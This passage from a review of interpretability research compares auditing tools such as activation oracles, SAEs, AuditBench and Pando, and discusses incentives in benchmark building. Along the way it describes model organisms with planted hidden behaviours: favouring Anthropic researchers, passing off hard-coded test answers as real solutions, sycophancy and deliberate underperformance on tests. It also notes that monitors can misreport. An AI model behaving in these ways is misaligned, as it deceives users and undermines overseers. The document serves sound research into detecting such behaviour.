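The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when someone raised specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with SAE features, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion. No white-box tool helped with the models that favoured Anthropic researchers, but with scaffolded user sampling the agent discovered the behaviour in two of them, in 15 and 14 of 16 audits. When these models wrote the user's side of a conversation,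 they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated such people.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. To use it, a researcher saves an activation *v* from the original model and writes the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder token and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds *v* to the activation *h* at the placeholder:

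*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

The formula scales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it. If *h* has length 10 and *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5, the researcher adds (6, 8). The question can be anything, such as whether the text is positive or what the model is trying to do.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. The tasks were answering questions about a model's system prompt, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. None of the examples came from a model with a planted secret, but the oracles could still extract some secrets from such models. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. An oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method.

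Oracles often guess wrongly and do not indicate when they are unsure. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, add that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor could have read the text instead. Repeating the question helps identify unreliable answers. In their version of the secret-word test, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. At least eight of ten answers agreed on only 19.4% of the items, but for those items the shared answer was correct 94.3% of the time.

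### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to make the agent more successful, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. As a result, it had only about a 15% success rate at finding the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed.

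Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and half of these audits pursued suspicions raised in the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model claim faults it did not have. On the document-trained models without KTO, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points, and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

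The agent also sometimes had the right evidence but misread it. One model passed off hard-coded test answers as real solutions to programming problems. The SAE tool showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

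An AuditBench score therefore depends on the tool, how its developers packaged the output, and the skill of one small model. That makes the score useful to people who want to run automated audits, since they need to know how well the combination works. It is harder to use as a measure of how much SAE features reveal, because a low score could result from any of the three, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

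### Pando

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. If a model will describe its hidden behaviour when given the right prompt, a white-box tool may appear to reveal something the auditor could have learned by asking. *Pando* therefore controls what each model will say about itself.

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Each input lists ten fields, such as the car's colour and horsepower, and each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of them. They trained a third of the models to explain their answers truthfully, a third to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third to give no explanation.

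Every method gets the same ten random inputs and the model's answers to them. One black-box method also gets the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtain by having the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". Each white-box method also gets the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 then proposes a rule, and GPT-4.1 uses it to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs.

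Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. For the best possible auditor,

gain in accuracy from *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Here *I* is the information that *W* provides about the answer beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* provide. If *I* is zero, the tool cannot help even a perfect auditor. If it is 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points.

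The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions. The gradient method measures how much a small change to each field would affect the model's preference for "yes" over "no". RelP, the circuit-finding method that did well on MIB, refines the same idea.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
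| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, only RelP and the gradient method clearly improved on the ten examples alone. RelP's advantage was larger for identifying which fields mattered. On the models without explanations, it scored 78.4 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, compared with 61.6 for the examples alone.

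To find out why the other tools added so little, Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores each tool gave five of the fields in 80 car-buying models. Whether a field was part of the model's rule accounted for an additional 55.5% of the variance in RelP's scores and 19.0% in the gradient method's, but at most 2.3% in those of the other tools they analysed. For the logit lens, 46.8% of the variance depended on which field was being scored. A tool that gives colour a high score in every model can't show which models use colour to decide.

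The gains are modest, though. A simple program that had no access to the models' internals, but assumed that the rule was a decision tree, scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 in the three settings. Knowing the form of the rule helped nearly as much as RelP did, and an auditor of an ordinary model would not know it. Pando also suits gradient methods because each field has its own words in the input, whereas a tendency such as flattery is not tied to particular words.

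### Equal inputs or equal budgets

Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers should compare each white-box method with a black-box baseline that has the same examples and the same budget. AuditBench does not meet this standard. Petri started conversations with each model from 106 different instructions, and the agent could aim the scaffolded tools at whatever behaviour it suspected, but the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools all used activations from 50 general prompts. A model that treats Anthropic researchers differently may show little sign of it on prompts that don't mention Anthropic. The black-box tools may therefore have done better partly because they had more chances to trigger the behaviour. But the agent scored 30.9% with Petri, below its score with chat alone, so more conversations did not guarantee success.

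The argument for AuditBench's approach is that real auditors are not limited to ten random inputs. They can try thousands of prompts with little effort, which is an advantage of black-box methods. Fixed inputs also prevent a tool from suggesting what to try next, which is how SAE features helped to expose the model that was sceptical of regulation. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose letting the agent choose its own inputs in future.

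As with labelled examples in AxBench, what should be held equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. Giving tools equal inputs shows whether one extracts extra information from the same evidence. An auditor choosing a tool would learn more from a comparison in which each tool uses the same total resources, which neither benchmark provides. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) comes closer in a test on medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. Each use of a white-box tool takes up two of the auditor's 15 turns.

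Even that leaves out the work of building the tools. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 hours of processor time to train an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B. Shenoy and colleagues used about 600 specially trained models to build their introspection adapter, a small set of added weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviours. The adapter scored 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the best existing tool in their comparison. Such tools need to be built only once for each base model, so the work per audit falls as the number of audits increases.

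### The Model Organism Lottery

Both benchmarks are useful only if tools that find planted behaviours can also find behaviours that emerge during ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily tools can find it. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made 61 models from two base models of about a billion parameters each, using seven training recipes.

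They adjusted the training so that different versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often. AuditBench does not control for this, so a tool may do better on some of the benchmark's models only because their behaviour is more obvious.

Even with this control, the tools' success varied widely between recipes, and the recipe that made one behaviour easiest to find often did not do so for another. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the cake models, which suggests that the variation was not just chance. The most realistic recipe, which built the behaviour into the data from a normal stage of the model's development, usually produced some of the hardest models for activation oracles and steering.

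Szablewski and colleagues made another 96 models by training each one on the answers of a model that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles averaged 16.3% accuracy on these models, compared with 41.1% on the originals. This may be because the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the activations that training on another model's answers does not reproduce. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

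AuditBench's four training set-ups partly protect against this problem, but also illustrate it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that a white-box method based on how fine-tuning changed a model's weights did much better than earlier tools on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on those trained on conversations. A black-box method did as well as the white-box one. A benchmark with a different mix of training set-ups could therefore rank the tools differently, and nobody knows which mix best represents behaviours that arise unintentionally.

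Planting a behaviour can also damage a model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues found that Pando's models had become worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of them with a different method, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but the damage may partly explain Pando's poor result for the logit lens.

Some planted behaviours may also be too weak, and if a model rarely shows its behaviour, an audit can fail however good the tool is. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3 14B did. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more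 strongly than the original Llama, but this is a lower standard.

### Which approaches are missing

| Approach | AuditBench | Pando |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | None | None |
| Mechanistic interpretability | SAEs and the logit lens | SAEs, the logit lens, circuit tracing and RelP |
| Representation engineering | Steering vectors | None |

Activation oracles do not fit neatly into any of the three approaches. Karvonen and colleagues say that the method gives up mechanistic understanding in exchange for a simple way to ask questions. The oracles' success on AuditBench is therefore evidence for using a model's internals, but not for any particular theory of how those internals work.

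Probes are at a disadvantage in an open-ended audit because they need a named concept and labelled examples. An auditor could still train one to check a suspicion, or keep a collection of probes for common kinds of misconduct. Shenoy and colleagues describe an earlier contest, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. None of the ten detection methods, which included probing, prompting and further training, did so reliably. Bauer and colleagues gave oracles extra training on narrow tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

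Circuit tracing appears only in Pando, where the score depends on predicting the model's answers. The method could identify the mechanism correctly and still score poorly if GPT-5.1 could not turn the tracing output into a rule.

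## What researchers gain and lose by comparing methods

A researcher could add a probe to AuditBench or a steering vector to Pando, but might get little in return for the work. The incentive explanation for the shortage of head-to-head tests runs as follows:

1. To compare methods fairly, researchers have to master their rivals' tools as well as their own.
2. Journals, conferences and employers reward new methods more than comparisons of existing ones.
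3. Losing a comparison is costly for a group whose reputation rests on one method.
4. Researchers therefore tend to test their methods against familiar or weak competitors, or leave the comparison to someone else.

Developers' tests can favour their own methods without any dishonesty. The best measurements of how often this happens come from computational biology and statistics.

### How developers rate their own methods

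In *The self-assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. None presented its method as good but not the best. They partly blame referees and journals for making authors "judge, jury and executioner" by requiring them to compare new methods with existing ones. Most of the papers that reported the best performance used only one or two performance measures. When authors used more than two, most of their methods did not come first on every measure.

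*The self-assessment trap*, a 2011 Simply Statistics blog post about that survey, describes a series of conference talks about software for matching short fragments of DNA to a genome. Every speaker showed a table with their own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. The speakers had a reason to favour their own programs, but no obvious reason to favour Bowtie over the other competitors.

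Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, looked at articles on supervised classification, the task a probe performs, from seven leading journals. Of 55 articles that compared methods on real data, 43 introduced a new method and only 12 were purely comparisons of existing ones. None of the 43 reported that the new method did worse than its competitors, but only about a third claimed that it was generally more accurate. The others claimed that it did about as well, in many cases with some further advantage such as speed. Five of the 12 pure comparisons named no clear winner.

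A new method may win a comparison because it is better or because the comparison is biased toward it. To separate the two, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, checked how the same pairs of methods compared in different papers. All the methods prepare data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. When the newer method's developers ran the comparison, it beat the older method in 18 of 19 cases (94.7%). When researchers who had developed neither method compared the same pairs, the newer one won 64.3% of the time. The newer methods tended to be better, but less consistently than their developers' tests suggested. Buchka and colleagues present the study as an illustration. The person who extracted the results knew which papers came from the developers, and the analysis ignored the size of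 each win.

Selective reporting could produce much of this difference. Suppose a new method and an existing one are equally good, and each wins on half of all datasets. A researcher who tries five unrelated datasets has a 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%, chance of finding at least one on which the new method wins. Boulesteix and colleagues also describe less deliberate causes. Developers keep adjusting a new method until it suits the data they test it on. They also tend to accept a bad result from a rival's method, but would look for a bug if their own method did badly.

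These surveys show that researchers rarely publish comparisons in which their own method does worse overall, but not that they fear such results. A researcher may abandon a method that turned out worse, because nobody would want to use it.

### Who builds interpretability benchmarks

Most people who build interpretability benchmarks also develop methods. In four of the six benchmarks compared earlier, a method one of the builders helped develop came first on at least one ranking.

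| Benchmark | Leading method | Its link to the builders | A result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | DAS, by size of effect | Christopher Potts helped to develop it | A linear probe was more selective |
| SAEBench | Matryoshka SAE, on five of eight measures | Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda helped to develop it | Some other SAEs rebuilt activations slightly better |
| MIB | DAS, for finding variables | Atticus Geiger helped to develop it | It did not beat chance on addition in Gemma 2 |
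| AxBench | ReFT-r1, among representation methods | Wu and colleagues introduced it with the benchmark | Prompting steered better |
| AuditBench | Scaffolded black-box tools | They use general prompting techniques | They barely helped on the hardest models |
| Pando | RelP, when models did not explain themselves truthfully | It was an existing method | Asking worked better when models were truthful |

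This overlap does not prove bias, since someone who has worked on a problem for years may be well placed to build both a good method and a good test. DAS also learns from the effects of interventions, which MIB's variable track measures, so it would probably have done well no matter who ran the test.

The benchmark builders published some results against their own methods, and CausalGym even introduced the control task that exposed DAS's weakness. But reporting a few defeats does not rule out bias. Developers in the biology surveys also reported some, yet when Buchka and colleagues counted the separate tests within each paper, new methods won 83.2% of the time in their developers' tests and 61.2% in other researchers' tests. Six benchmarks are too few to calculate such a rate for interpretability methods, and nobody has yet independently rerun enough of these comparisons to do so.

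Boulesteix and colleagues consider a comparison neutral if it is the main purpose of the article and if its authors are reasonably neutral and choose the methods, data and measures rationally. They would regard someone who published a competing method six months earlier as less neutral than someone who has merely used several of the methods. By these criteria, most interpretability benchmarks fall short more on the neutrality of their authors than on making comparison their main purpose.

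Readers can partly correct for this by ignoring the builders' own entry, as the blogger did with the tables that featured Bowtie. With ReFT-r1 set aside, prompting still comes first at steering in AxBench, and DiffMean and the probe still detect concepts better than SAEs. Wu and colleagues did not develop any of these remaining methods, so the ranking among them is more trustworthy than ReFT-r1's lead over them.

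Boulesteix and colleagues warn that researchers who introduce a method may give competing methods too little attention, which can make those methods look worse than they are. This may have happened to sparse autoencoders in AxBench, since Arad and colleagues later got better results from them by choosing the features more carefully.

### The work of using a rival's method

Some methods take much more work to include in a comparison than others. DiffMean is a subtraction, and the labelled examples for one AxBench concept cost less than a cent. Training an SAE is a much larger job, and SAEBench trained more than 200. Public collections such as GemmaScope have removed much of this work, but only for some models. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

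Using a tool well can be harder than obtaining it. BlackboxNLP explains why interpretability needs more checking, citing a 2026 report that activation oracles are difficult to use in practice. AuditBench's agent also struggled to use several tools, some of which made it less successful than it was with chat alone.

Researchers can save work by copying a rival's published score, as both replies to AxBench did, but this makes the comparison less reliable.

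The effort of learning a rival's tools also helps to explain why tests within an approach are more common than tests between approaches. The incommensurability argument does not explain this difference. Someone who has built the software to evaluate one SAE can evaluate another with little extra work. Adding a circuit method or a steering vector means learning a different set of tools and the mistakes that experienced users know to avoid.

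Outside researchers cannot run some comparisons because the models are closed. They cannot read the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in Anthropic's auditing game, so they cannot find out whether a probe would have exposed its hidden objective faster than an SAE did. The six benchmarks avoid this problem by using models with public weights. But supporters of a method that does badly on those models can still argue that it would do better on larger ones that only a few companies can examine.

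### Credit for comparisons

Several workshop organisers and researchers say that checking other people's work brings little reward. BlackboxNLP's 2026 call for papers says that studies testing whether known interpretability results hold up are "typically challenging to publish". The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP says that negative results are especially hard to publish in language processing because nearly everyone focuses on improving benchmark scores. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers under pressure to publish new work gain little prestige from "cleaning work", particularly when it concerns a small part of someone else's paper.

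These are informed opinions, but all three come from people who were promoting a remedy, and none measured the problem. However, Boulesteix and colleagues say that good comparison studies usually attract many readers and citations, even though journal editors find them less exciting. Simply Statistics adds that journals usually welcome papers about competition results.

Recent history also counts against the simple argument that researchers rarely compare methods because they get little credit for it. Five of the six benchmarks appeared in 2025 or 2026, before conferences had done much to reward such work. One possible reason is that SAEs had become so prominent that any test of them was bound to interest people, whatever the result. A large comparison with a surprising result can make a researcher's reputation, as a new method can. The lack of credit is probably a bigger obstacle to routine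 work, such as rerunning DiffMean on someone else's 500 concepts.

The evidence that losing a comparison harms researchers is even weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, but published a study in which SAEs did worse. Google DeepMind researchers also published a negative result about SAEs, even though the company had released its own set of SAEs, GemmaScope. Both groups could move on to other methods, which might be harder for a student whose thesis depends on SAEs or a start-up that sells tools based on them.

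Published losses are also a biased sample, because they leave out any that researchers kept to themselves. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that independently try the same promising but mistaken idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One gets a good result by chance, another adjusts the method until it wins, and both publish. Some interpretability researchers may have dropped comparisons in the same way, but nobody can tell from the published record how many.

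### Funding, venues and Anthropic's influence

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the field up to 2024 describes several conditions that could strengthen these incentives. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Many newcomers entered the field through MATS, a training programme for research on AI safety. They suggest that some of the money could disappear, and many researchers might leave, if the safety community lost faith in the approach.

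The grants supported mechanistic interpretability in general, and by then the label covered most work on a model's internals. A researcher who found that probes beat SAEs could switch to probes and still be doing what many people called mechanistic interpretability. Such funding therefore gives researchers less reason to avoid a comparison they could lose than a grant for one particular method would. But unlike DARPA's grants for speech recognition, it gives them no reason to enter one.

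Separate venues made it easier to leave out a rival's method, because a reviewer who has never read the probing literature is unlikely to ask why a paper doesn't include a probe for comparison. Language researchers had their own interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and the ACL conference added an interpretability track in 2020. Mechanistic researchers preferred general machine learning conferences and set up new workshops. ACL's restrictions on sharing papers before review, which it later dropped, also discouraged them from submitting there. Some people in the AI safety community opposed publishing mechanistic work at all because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems.

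This separation was already weakening when Saphra and Wiegreffe were writing. The BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel with mechanistic researchers in 2023, and its organisers based a competition on MIB in 2025. Separate venues therefore explain the lack of comparisons in the early 2020s better than the lack of comparisons in 2026.

Anthropic's choice of topic also strongly influenced what others studied. After the company published promising results with SAEs in 2023, many researchers took up the method, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups from 2024 alone. When so many people adopt one tool at once, they naturally try to improve it and compare new versions with recent ones, which leads to benchmarks such as SAEBench. Wide adoption can also lead to tests between approaches, but only later, when enough people have put enough work into the tool to want to know whether it is effective.

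### Other reasons for a low turnout

The 2025 BlackboxNLP competition attracted only four teams, which fits the incentive explanation but does not prove it. The low turnout was not due to a lack of interest in the workshop, which received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three papers about competition entries (BlackboxNLP, 2025). Many interpretability researchers evidently knew about the event but submitted other work.

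Technical difficulty may have kept some teams from entering, since even one of the strongest entries was incomplete. But teams could enter for GPT-2 small alone, which needs far less computing power, so difficulty better explains why entries were incomplete than why other teams didn't enter.

The schedule is a more plausible obstacle. Teams had 11 weeks between the call for entries and the deadline, which favoured people who already had a suitable method and knew the benchmark. Several entrants had helped create MIB, which fits this explanation. Their participation also supports the claim that learning unfamiliar tools is a large part of the work of comparing methods.

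Other researchers may have doubted, with good reason, that MIB's scores identify the right circuit. Yet some later used the benchmark in their own papers, where they had no deadline, could choose which metric to emphasise, and could present the result as support for their main claim. This suggests that doubts about MIB were not decisive, but either the short deadline or weak rewards could explain why they stayed away. Asking non-participants for their reasons would settle this better than any turnout figure.

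Organisers elsewhere offer entrants more. FEBS Network's *Can crowd-sourcing help advance open science?* draws on more than 60 DREAM Challenges, a series of biology and medicine contests that Stolovitzky, who co-wrote the 2011 survey, helped to develop. Such contests often give entrants prizes or make them co-authors of the paper that reports the results. BlackboxNLP's entrants could publish a paper about their own method, but of the people who wrote those papers, only Arad and Belinkov, who were also organisers, are credited on the eight-author paper about the competition's results.

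### Attempts to change the rewards

In 2026, BlackboxNLP tried a different kind of contest. Its Reproducibility Challenge invited researchers to take a published paper and test how well its results hold up, with submissions due at the end of July. BlackboxNLP suggested four kinds of contribution:

- **Baselines:** tune the competing methods more carefully, or add stronger and more recent ones.
- **Ablation:** remove parts of a method to see which of them produce the gains.
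- **Generalizability:** try the method on other models, tasks or software.
- **Evaluation:** apply other metrics, or test whether the method is useful to people.

The challenge partly addresses each premise of the incentive argument. Entrants can start from the original code, which reduces the work. They can submit a peer-reviewed paper of up to six pages, which suits a narrow finding with no new method. The organisers welcome negative results and describe the aim as enriching earlier work rather than questioning its validity, which may make a poor result less embarrassing for the original authors.

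The challenge is less suited to producing head-to-head tests. Entrants choose which paper to examine and which rivals to add, and normally only contributions on baselines would bring in a rival method. An excellent study of an SAE method could compare it only with other SAEs. Still, an entry could supply the comparison that AxBench's critics left out by rerunning DiffMean and ReFT-r1 on the critics' concepts and under their scoring rules.

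Presenting at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, can bring more prestige than presenting at a workshop. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announced that the conference would try out the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge as an official track in 2026. Researchers present accepted studies alongside other papers, so an employer who values a NeurIPS presentation might value this work too. The track covers all of machine learning, so interpretability researchers must compete with everyone else for places.

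Lan and colleagues, most of whom are affiliated with the company Martian, propose a more ambitious change. They want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and unfinished experiments at any time after a paper appears. Users would develop guidelines from what they learned, and software would trace each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If somebody refuted an assumption, the platform would alert everyone following the claims that depend on it. To illustrate the need for it, they cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a mathematical operation. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that differences in experimental method had made their results impossible to compare.

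The platform would reward this work by recording each person's reviews, replications and corrections in a public profile, much as GitHub displays programmers' contributions. A profile would help someone's career only if employers and funders took it seriously, and they have little reason to until respected researchers use the platform. Lan and colleagues had not recruited any users when they published the proposal. They cite LessWrong, a forum where people already discuss such results without formal credit, as evidence that a community could form.

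Even a successful platform might not lead researchers to compare the approaches directly. The sample guidelines recommend a separate test for each technique: following a probe with an intervention, repeating activation patching with different prompts, checking how often an SAE feature misses its concept, and trying steering on varied benchmarks. A probe and an SAE feature could both pass their tests without anyone learning which detects the concept better.

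## Whether head-to-head testing is premature

Proposals to reward comparisons assume that interpretability would benefit from more of them now. There is also a case for waiting, on which a shortage of head-to-head tests is normal for a young field:

1. New methods need time to develop before they can compete with established ones.
2. A contest needs a score, and a score rewards what researchers can measure over what they understand.
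3. Researchers may abandon a method that loses early, even if it would have succeeded later.
4. Contests between the approaches should therefore wait.

The premises come from different writers, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

### Fields that recovered from neglect

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that researchers once treated neural networks as a joke and text generation as a niche topic, and that reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. He watched all three become central to AI, so he worries about the damage he could do by steering people away from a subject too soon. He wants interpretability research to continue in its "creative, chaotic way".

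His list contains only fields that succeeded, so we can learn little from it about how often patience works. Also, vision researchers came to accept neural networks because the networks won a contest, ImageNet. Potts, who helped build CausalGym, does not oppose testing. He recommends judging interpretability claim by claim instead of dismissing whole areas, and a head-to-head test is one way to judge a claim.

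Potts also concedes that interpretability has no clear success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. This is a reason to keep funding methods that currently perform worse than their rivals, and it is compatible with testing them to find that out.

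### The return of neurons

Interpretability researchers may have given up on individual neurons too early. They turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic researchers studying a small model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI researchers found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

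Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field misread the evidence. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Jobs that look unrelated often grew from one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes neurons as sparse, predictable, and easy to summarize.

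Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Changes in the models may also explain part of the difference. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture. Even an accurate head-to-head test on the older models might therefore have been misleading about newer ones.

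However, researchers moved away from neurons without first testing them against the alternatives. Cammarata says a few striking cases persuaded the field, such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another was a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. It was the only circuit of its kind that they showed, and he now thinks it was ordinary composition of simpler features. When Mueller and colleagues later compared neurons with SAE features in MIB, the SAE features had almost no advantage. An earlier comparison might have kept more researchers interested in neurons.

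### When a score displaces understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog essay, distinguishes between learning something real about how a model works and improving a chosen metric, such as a monitor's performance. It argues that people who try to track both end up tracking only the metric, because a better score is the easiest kind of progress to recognise. Work on a model's internals also takes more resources than prompting, yet has to outperform it. The research that survives is therefore whatever beat that baseline, whether or not anyone learned anything from it.

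The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer *V* turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor *R* turns the description back into an activation. Training aims for

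*R*(*V*(*h*)) ≈ *h*

A description therefore scores well if *R* can rebuild the activation from it, and training does not directly reward faithfulness. AI agents equipped with NLAs still outperformed baselines on a benchmark in which they investigate a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed without that model's training data, while the team that lacked such data in Anthropic's earlier auditing game could not.

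NLAs' inventors warn that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the verbalizer might describe something the activation does not contain. The essay concludes that NLAs do not explain the mechanism and may also fail as a safety tool, because a monitor that uses them could report thoughts the model never had.

That danger is a stronger reason to improve the test than to skip it. Researchers could measure how often an NLA reports a hidden motive in models that have none, much as CausalGym checked whether DAS would find a link between singular subjects and the word "dog". The essay gives no example of valuable work that researchers dropped because of a poor score, so its claim that researchers will always follow the score remains a prediction.

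Researchers who avoid head-to-head tests still score their methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team says it learned little from this, because nobody knew what it meant when the error fell but did not reach zero. It says it learned far more by testing SAE probes against ordinary probes on new kinds of text.

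### Criteria before contests

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, developing methods before they settled what explanations are for and how to judge them. Only 11% of the conference papers in their survey formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

They consider the objection that practice often precedes theory in machine learning, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning researchers could manage without theory because benchmarks showed them which methods worked, and explainability has no such signal. The lack of a signal makes contests look more urgent, but it also supports part of the case for waiting, because a contest may lead researchers to optimise the wrong thing if they have not agreed what an explanation should do.

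Meanwhile, people are already choosing between methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. About 53% had picked their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% partly because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it, and 44% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, and most respondents used methods that score the importance of each input, which fall outside the three approaches. Still, the survey suggests that people rely on popularity and convenience when no trusted test exists.

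The criticism applies mainly to methods meant to help people do something. It exempts research that studies a model's internals mainly for scientific understanding. For that research, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes that claims should be falsifiable (a test could show them to be wrong), reproducible (they hold up across runs and small changes), and predictive (they predict how the model will behave in new conditions).

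The paper illustrates these with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose one neuron causes the masculine "el", and all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the training data perfectly, but they predict different responses to a man who isn't a doctor, so a sentence about such a man can show which explanation is wrong.

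The paper rates four families of methods against its standards:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks built to base their answers on concepts that experts have named. "Attention" means explaining an answer by which words the model attended to. None of the four meets all three standards. One problem with SAEs is that their features depend on the training data. In one case, a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat-formatted text did not carry over to web text.

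These ratings are judgements rather than results from a common test, and they leave out circuits and steering vectors, so they cannot rank the three approaches. But they show that a method can be tested seriously before it can outperform its rivals. A new method may reasonably lose to a well-tuned probe for a while, but its developers should still be able to say what result would prove one of its explanations wrong.

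### DeepMind and Anthropic change their aims

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it would focus on problems that matter for making the arrival of artificial general intelligence safe. Because researchers cannot yet study future systems, each project needs a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the real one. Nanda and colleagues recommend spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate, and say that comparing against baselines is crucial when proposing a method.

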